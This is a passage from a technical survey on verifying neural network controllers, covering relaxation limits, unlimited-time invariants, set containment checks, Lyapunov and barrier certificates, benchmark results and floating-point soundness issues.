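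Mao and colleagues extend the limits to joint relaxations. They study the tightest possible layer-by-layer method, which computes the smallest convex set around each layer's behaviour. In their example, the first layer turns a square of inputs into pairs (u₁, u₂) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur but 0 at the midpoint.

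For any set of inputs with more than one point, and for any error, however large, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the method is off by at least that much. The same holds for methods that relax several layers jointly, as long as those layers are only a fixed fraction of the total. The proof inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged, which separates the two parts of the network that would have to be relaxed together. The limits also apply to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked them.

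### Why the positive results don't contradict them

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set and any tolerance δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that propagating intervals through the network gives the function's range on every box to within δ at each end.

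This doesn't contradict the three-point theorem, because even a tiny error matters next to a class boundary. The network's output changes sign between the classes, so it is close to zero on boxes close enough to the boundary, where an error of δ can make the bounds include the wrong sign. If there is a gap between the boxes, a function can equal 1 on one class and −1 on the other, and a tolerance of 0.5 is enough. The limit for networks with one hidden layer therefore doesn't apply to deeper networks.

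Nor does it contradict the result about max(x, y), which requires an error of exactly zero on every box. On a single box, zero error is easy to achieve. The network

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y))

equals max(x, y) on [0, 1] × [0, 1], and even intervals give exactly [0, 1] for it, because the outer ReLU cuts off everything above 1. But for x and y in [0, 0.5], intervals still give an upper bound of 1 instead of 0.5.

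Mao and colleagues use a similar cut-off to prove that every network has an equivalent one for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives the exact range on a given set. They present this as an advantage over separate relaxations. The cut-off alone doesn't show an advantage, because it also works for intervals, and it requires knowing the true range in advance. Their analysis of max(x, y) is better evidence, because relaxing the ReLU together with both inputs is exact on every box.

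| Relaxation | Networks | Input sets | Error | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Some network close to a given function | All boxes | At most δ | Yes |
| Intervals | Any network that classifies the three points | Boxes up to the class boundary | None that changes the sign | No |
| Triangle | Any network equal to max(x, y) | All boxes | Zero | No |
| Best layer-by-layer | Some network equal to a given one | One given set | Zero | Yes |
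| Best layer-by-layer | Every network | One given set | Below a fixed limit | No |

### Feeding the set back

For many safety claims, a convex set is precise enough at the last step. A linear expression, such as the gap between two cars minus 1.4 times the rear car's speed, has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex set around it. The analysis loses precision when it passes the convex set through another nonlinear operation, which can happen many times if the controller acts 50 times. Claims that need only one step, such as invariance, avoid most of these operations.

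Suppose a loop replaces both x and y with 0.8·max(x, y) at every step, starting from [0, 1] × [0, 1], and the verifier encloses the result in a box each time. The true values shrink by 20% per step, but a bound 1.5 times too large at each step makes them appear to grow by 20%.

| Method | Upper bound on max(x, y) | Upper bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 110 |
| Zonotope or triangle | 1.5 | 6.2 |
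| Quadratic constraints | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| One split, or relaxing the ReLU with both inputs | 1 | 0.11 |

A modest improvement in the relaxation can thus determine whether a proof exists. The quadratic bound is still 21% too large, but the loop now shrinks. A verifier that tracked the fact that x and y are equal after the first step would make the error only once, even with the triangle.

Tightening a single convex set doesn't help if the true reachable set bends around the unsafe region, as it does when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The verifier then has to split the set or use a non-convex shape, such as the hybrid zonotopes in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*.

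The impossibility theorems don't imply that a particular trained controller will cause false alarms. Mao and colleagues build their networks specifically to make the relaxation imprecise, and they can make the error as large as they like partly by scaling up the output weights. A real controller may have few unstable neurons and may satisfy its safety claim by a comfortable margin. Training can also favour networks for which the relaxation is more precise.

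The approximation theorem concerns only the range of the network's output, so it doesn't guarantee controllers that intervals can verify in a closed loop. Even when that range is exact, intervals lose the link between action and state. The theorem also gives no training method, and its construction can be enormous. It adds up small bumps placed on boxes of one or more grid cells, and with six inputs and ten cells per input there are about 28 billion such boxes.

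Splitting can make any of these relaxations exact for a ReLU network, but some need more pieces than others. Mao and colleagues prove that, when the verifier splits on neuron signs, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than one that treats each neuron separately, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. Their comparison assumes the verifier keeps splitting until it can guarantee an exact range, whereas a safety proof can stop as soon as the bound rules out unsafe behaviour. Each piece also takes longer to analyse with the layer-by-layer relaxation. The winner of the 2026 competition for network verifiers relied mainly on fast linear bounds and many splits, which suggests that tighter relaxations don't yet reduce the number of pieces enough to make up for the extra time.

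## Which safety claims each domain can certify

Tighter sets usually let the verifier prove more over a fixed number of steps, but sometimes less over unlimited time. A proof over unlimited time requires an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves, and the tightest sets may keep moving or shrinking without ever forming one.

### Safety without a time limit

The competition's cruise-control proof covers 5 seconds, but a real cruise control runs for hours. Adding rounds doesn't solve this, because the time after the last round always stays uncovered. A verifier can instead compute the reachable sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, and check two conditions after each step:

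- None of the sets so far touches the danger.
- The newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones.

If both conditions hold, the proof covers all future time, because every state in the newest set also belongs to an earlier set, and the verifier has already computed where the loop goes from there.

The one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, x′ = 0.5x, shows how precision can keep a proof from finishing. If x starts in [0.8, 1], the exact sets are [0.4, 0.5], [0.2, 0.25] and so on. None lies inside an earlier one, so an exact star-set analysis never finishes, even though the loop is safe. If the verifier first enlarges the starting set to [0, 1], the next set is [0, 0.5], which lies inside [0, 1], so the proof is complete after one step.

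### Rectangles, octagons and a template without position

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for proving that a network keeps a plant safe for unlimited time. It computes unions of template polyhedra and checks the two conditions after every step. The result is inconclusive if a set touches the unsafe states, and the method may also run forever.

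Their main example is a cruise control in which the front car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, the network either speeds up or slows down the rear car by 1 metre per second squared. The danger is a gap of zero or less. A controller that always brakes would be safe but useless, so training rewarded the network for keeping a gap of about 10 metres. Bacci and colleagues analysed one such controller with three shapes:

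- **Rectangles** reached a gap of zero, a false alarm, because they bound the two positions separately.
- **Octagons** bound the gap directly and stayed clear of zero, but the analysis never ended. The front car moves 2.8 metres per step, so every new octagon contains positions that no earlier one did.
- **A custom template** bounds the gap but not the positions. Its sets stayed safe and eventually stopped covering new states, which proved the controller safe for all time.

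Octagons are more precise than the custom polyhedra. An octagon over the six state variables has 72 directions, including all eight in the custom template, so the octagon around any set of states lies inside the custom polyhedron around it. The extra directions only describe where on the road the cars are, which doesn't affect whether they crash.

Program analysers often handle such growth by widening, which drops a bound that keeps increasing. The custom template has the same effect, but the user must choose in advance which bounds to drop. Widening might also let the octagon analysis finish, though Bacci and colleagues did not test this.

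They gave the verifier 300 seconds per controller. The steps, polyhedra and times in the table are averages over the successful proofs.

| Task | Shape | Proved safe | Steps to invariant | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact readings | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
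| Cruise control, readings off by up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

On the bouncing ball, which has only two state variables, the choice of shape made little difference. On the other two tasks, only the custom templates, which ignore position, produced any proofs.

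With small errors in the distance and speed readings, the number of cruise-control proofs fell from 20 to 5. A missing proof may mean an unsafe controller, a false alarm or a timeout, so this drop doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that most of the controllers stopped being safe. The printed starting values for this task also look wrong, and the experiments probably used others. The printed values allow a gap of 30 metres with the rear car 8 metres per second faster. Braking at 1 metre per second squared would then take 32 metres, so even a controller that always brakes would crash.

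Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which failed on every controller. They analysed the network alone to find the range of readings under which each action is possible, then used those ranges as rules for the plant. One likely reason it failed is that the boundary between two actions usually runs diagonally, so the boxes around the two regions overlap, and the verifier has to allow both actions in the overlap.

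### Checking whether one set contains another

A bounded-time proof only has to check each computed set against the unsafe states. An unlimited-time proof also has to check whether one computed set contains another, and the difficulty of that check depends on the domain. The table shows how much computation the containment check takes for sets with p dimensions. Most of the entries come from *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023).

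| Outer set | How to check containment | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Compare 2p bounds | Proportional to p |
| Template polyhedron, m directions | Compare m bounds | Proportional to m |
| Zonotope, exact | No fast method known | Exponential in the worst case |
| Zonotope, approximate | Solve a linear program | About p⁶ |
| Polyhedron from linear bounds | Eliminate the network's inputs, then compare | Exponential in the worst case |
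| CH-Zonotope, approximate | Multiply matrices | About p³ |

Two boxes, or two polyhedra with the same template, are easy to compare because their faces point in the same directions. One contains the other if its bound is at least as large in every direction. Two zonotopes usually have faces in different directions, and the number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A polyhedron from linear bounds describes outputs in terms of inputs, so the verifier has to eliminate the input variables before it can compare output sets.

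The CH-Zonotope, which Müller and colleagues designed to make this check fast, is the sum of a zonotope and a box. The zonotope part has exactly as many generators as dimensions, and none of them is a combination of the others. To test whether such a set contains another zonotope with the same centre, the verifier:

1. Writes each generator of the inner set as a combination of the outer set's generators.
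2. Adds up the absolute values of the coefficients for each outer generator.
3. Confirms containment if no total exceeds 1.

Suppose the outer generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with no box, and the inner ones are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The inner generators have coefficients (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0) in terms of the outer ones. The absolute values of these coefficients total 1 for the first outer generator and 0.5 for the second. Neither total exceeds 1, so the outer set contains the inner one. If the centres differ, or the inner box is wider than the outer box, the verifier treats the offset or excess width as extra generators of the inner set.

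The test can miss a containment but never confirms a false one. Before using a set as the outer set, the verifier merges its surplus generators into p new ones, which enlarges the set slightly. Merging also limits the number of generators, so later steps don't get slower.

Müller and colleagues built the domain for classifiers that apply the same layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. Once one computed set lies inside the previous one, it must contain the final result for every input. Their tool was about 100 times as fast as earlier ones on these networks. The same test would work for a control loop if all the sets up to that point are safe. But most benchmark plants have at most twelve state variables, and Müller and colleagues report that the linear-program check loses almost no precision in up to ten dimensions. A faster test would therefore mainly help with controllers that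 carry a large memory from step to step.

Imprecision can make one computed set more likely to contain another. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) used containment to shorten proofs about image classifiers. Proving that no 2-by-2 patch can change the answer for one handwritten digit takes 729 proofs, but they stopped each proof as soon as its set fell inside one they had already verified. On one network, the verified set contained 61% of the patch sets after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. They suggest that this happens because the computed sets become looser from layer to layer and because the network maps similar images to similar values. They propagated zonotopes but used boxes as the outer sets, because general zonotopes were too slow to compare.

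### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A verifier can also prove safety for unlimited time without tracking reachable sets. The user supplies a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step, it is a Lyapunov function, and the state can never return to a higher value of V. Engineers often train a second neural network to represent V.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* expresses this as a condition on a single step. Let g(x) be the next state, B a box around the target, ρ a threshold and κ a small positive number. For every x in B, at least one of the following must hold:

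- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B.

The states in B with V below ρ then form an invariant set, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the target. The first option lets the verifier skip the rest of the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* notes that without this option, the check would often fail even for a valid V.

For the loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, V = x² + y² falls by 19% per step. If B is [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and ρ is 1, the invariant is the unit disc. The corner (1, 1) moves out of the box, to (0, 1.27), but the verifier can skip this corner because V is 2 at (1, 1), which is greater than ρ.

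The verifier checks the condition with linear bounds on small boxes, and no error carries over from one step to the next. However, the boxes have to cover the whole region, including states that the loop never reaches from the starting set.

In continuous time, V must decrease along every trajectory, and no trajectory may leave through a face of the box while V is below the threshold. Close to the target, V and its rate of decrease both approach zero, so even a tiny relaxation error can make the check fail. The verifier therefore excludes a small region around the target and proves only that every trajectory enters that region and stays there.

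A barrier function h proves safety without requiring the state to settle, so it suits systems that keep moving, such as a car in traffic. The function is positive or zero on a chosen set of safe states, and the verifier checks that h never falls faster than αh, for some positive number α. As h approaches zero, the allowed rate of decrease also approaches zero, so h can't become negative.

A control barrier function only requires that some allowed action keeps h from falling too fast. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, checking the corners of the allowed range is enough. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to such functions when h is a neural network. The result proves that a safe action exists in every state, but not that the trained controller chooses it.

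*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) looks for the largest set of states in which suitable actions can keep the system safe forever. Its plant model combines a standard model with a neural network that corrects the standard model's errors. The method uses intervals to compute one set inside this largest set and another that contains it. Suitable actions can keep the system safe forever from every state in the inner set and from no state outside the outer set.

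Lyapunov functions also help prove that a system reaches a goal, because they don't require all trajectories to arrive at the same step. Akinwande and colleagues count a goal as reached if every starting state gets there at some step, which may differ between states. A forward analysis that keeps one set per step can prove this directly only if the whole set is inside the goal at some step. Otherwise it has to split the starting set.

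### Spacecraft docking

No tool proved the docking benchmark in the 2026 closed-loop competition. A spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The plant is linear with four state variables. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and acts once per second for 40 seconds. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew very rapidly. JuliaReach was not precise enough either, and the other two tools reported no result.

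Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, the only nonlinear one in the competition. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so no single template direction can express the claim. The verifier has to bound speed from above and distance from below.

The starting set also leaves a very small margin. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest corner, the distance is 99 and the limit is 0.403, while the highest starting speed is 0.396. An over-approximation that adds 0.008 to the speed there would raise a false alarm. JuliaReach proved the claim after its developers halved the velocity ranges, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 and makes the margin about 28 times as large. Both the shape of the condition and the small margin seem to matter, but the results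 don't separate their effects.

### Balancing a pole

In the competition's cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within ±0.001. The angle starts anywhere within ±0.1, so the computed set must become about 100 times narrower.

If each round multiplies the old width by 0.98 and adds an error δ, the width settles at 50δ. To end within ±0.001, the verifier can add an error of at most 0.00002 per round.

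CORA did this in 227 seconds, but only with each starting range cut to 40% of its width. With four state variables, the resulting box has 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the whole starting set would take 81 boxes of that size, or about five hours at the same speed. The outer boxes start further from upright, though, so they may be harder to verify.

In 2021, Bacci and colleagues proved unlimited-time safety for three of six cart-pole controllers with the same control period. Their claim covers a longer time but is much less strict, since the pole only has to stay within 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) of upright. The competition's limit is about 200 times narrower and also applies to the cart's position, so a template that ignores position couldn't express the competition's claim. The plants and controllers also differ, but the comparison suggests that a longer horizon doesn't necessarily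 make a claim harder to prove.

### Telling a false alarm from a real fault

Most tools look for a real violation first, to avoid spending time trying to prove false claims. CORA simulates random runs, and CROWN-Reach uses a sampling-based search. α,β-CROWN starts from many candidate states and uses gradient descent to move them towards a violation. If it has to split the box later, it searches again in each piece, where a violation may be easier to find.

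Because simulations have numerical errors, CORA and JuliaReach then confirm the failing run by computing an enclosure that is guaranteed to contain the true trajectory. To prove failure, the whole enclosure must lie inside the unsafe region at some moment, whereas a safety proof requires it to stay outside that region at all times. The enclosure starts from a single state, which usually keeps it small enough to fit.

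Analyzing a single starting point works well when the violation is easy to reach. For the more robust of the two double-pendulum controllers, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every coordinate and took 0.4 seconds to confirm a violation within 18 control periods. It would have needed far more precision to prove anything about the full starting set.

Simulation can also disprove a claim of safety over unlimited time, because any unsafe system has a run that reaches an unsafe state after finitely many steps. The docking benchmark looks safe in simulation, but whether it stays safe over unlimited time remains an open question.

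### The plant model and the time step

Every certificate depends on the accuracy of the plant model. Adding disturbances and sensor errors to the model covers more real behaviour but makes the claim harder to prove, as when the number of cruise-control proofs fell from 20 to 5.

The time step is part of the model too. Bacci and colleagues, like Akinwande and colleagues, verify discrete-time systems. The competition's standard way of producing such a system from a continuous plant is Euler's method, which computes the next state as

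x + (rate of change) × (time step).

Approximating a continuous plant with Euler's method can underestimate growth. Suppose a state starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, Euler's method gives 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, after one second. The true value is e, about 2.72. A proof that the discrete model stays below 2.65 for that second would therefore not hold for the plant.

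A safety proof for unlimited time may still cover only discrete time steps. The invariants that Bacci and colleagues found hold at every step of their discrete models, but not necessarily between steps or for the continuous plant. Continuous-time tools such as CORA and JuliaReach avoid this problem by bounding the approximation error and enclosing the states between readings.

### Rounding errors

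Most proofs treat the network's weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format can't store 100,000,001, while subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. Two machines that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

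Rounding in the verifier may make its computed bounds slightly too tight. Rounding every bound outwards, as PyRAT can do, fixes this. Rounding in the deployed controller may also make it compute a slightly different function from the network in the proof. Outward rounding doesn't fix that unless the verifier also models how the controller rounds.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that such errors can be exploited by constructing images that fool networks a verifier had declared robust. It considers attackers who can choose only the input and those who can also supply the network. It recommends modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks with low-precision weights that avoid floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) likewise argues that a verifier's theoretical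 guarantee doesn't automatically hold for the deployed network.

For a controller that an engineer trained in good faith, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the safety margin. They matter more when two actions have almost equal scores. The integer programs of Bacci and colleagues allow both actions at an exact tie, but at a near-tie, rounding could make the real controller choose an action that the proof had ruled out. Allowing both actions whenever the scores differ by less than a proven rounding bound would prevent this, but it would make the sets slightly larger. If the controller outputs a number instead, the user can add the rounding bound to the model as a disturbance.

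Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number formats and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on such code, using problems with known answers, and notes that earlier attempts had mixed results. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can check some claims about networks with more than a million neurons.
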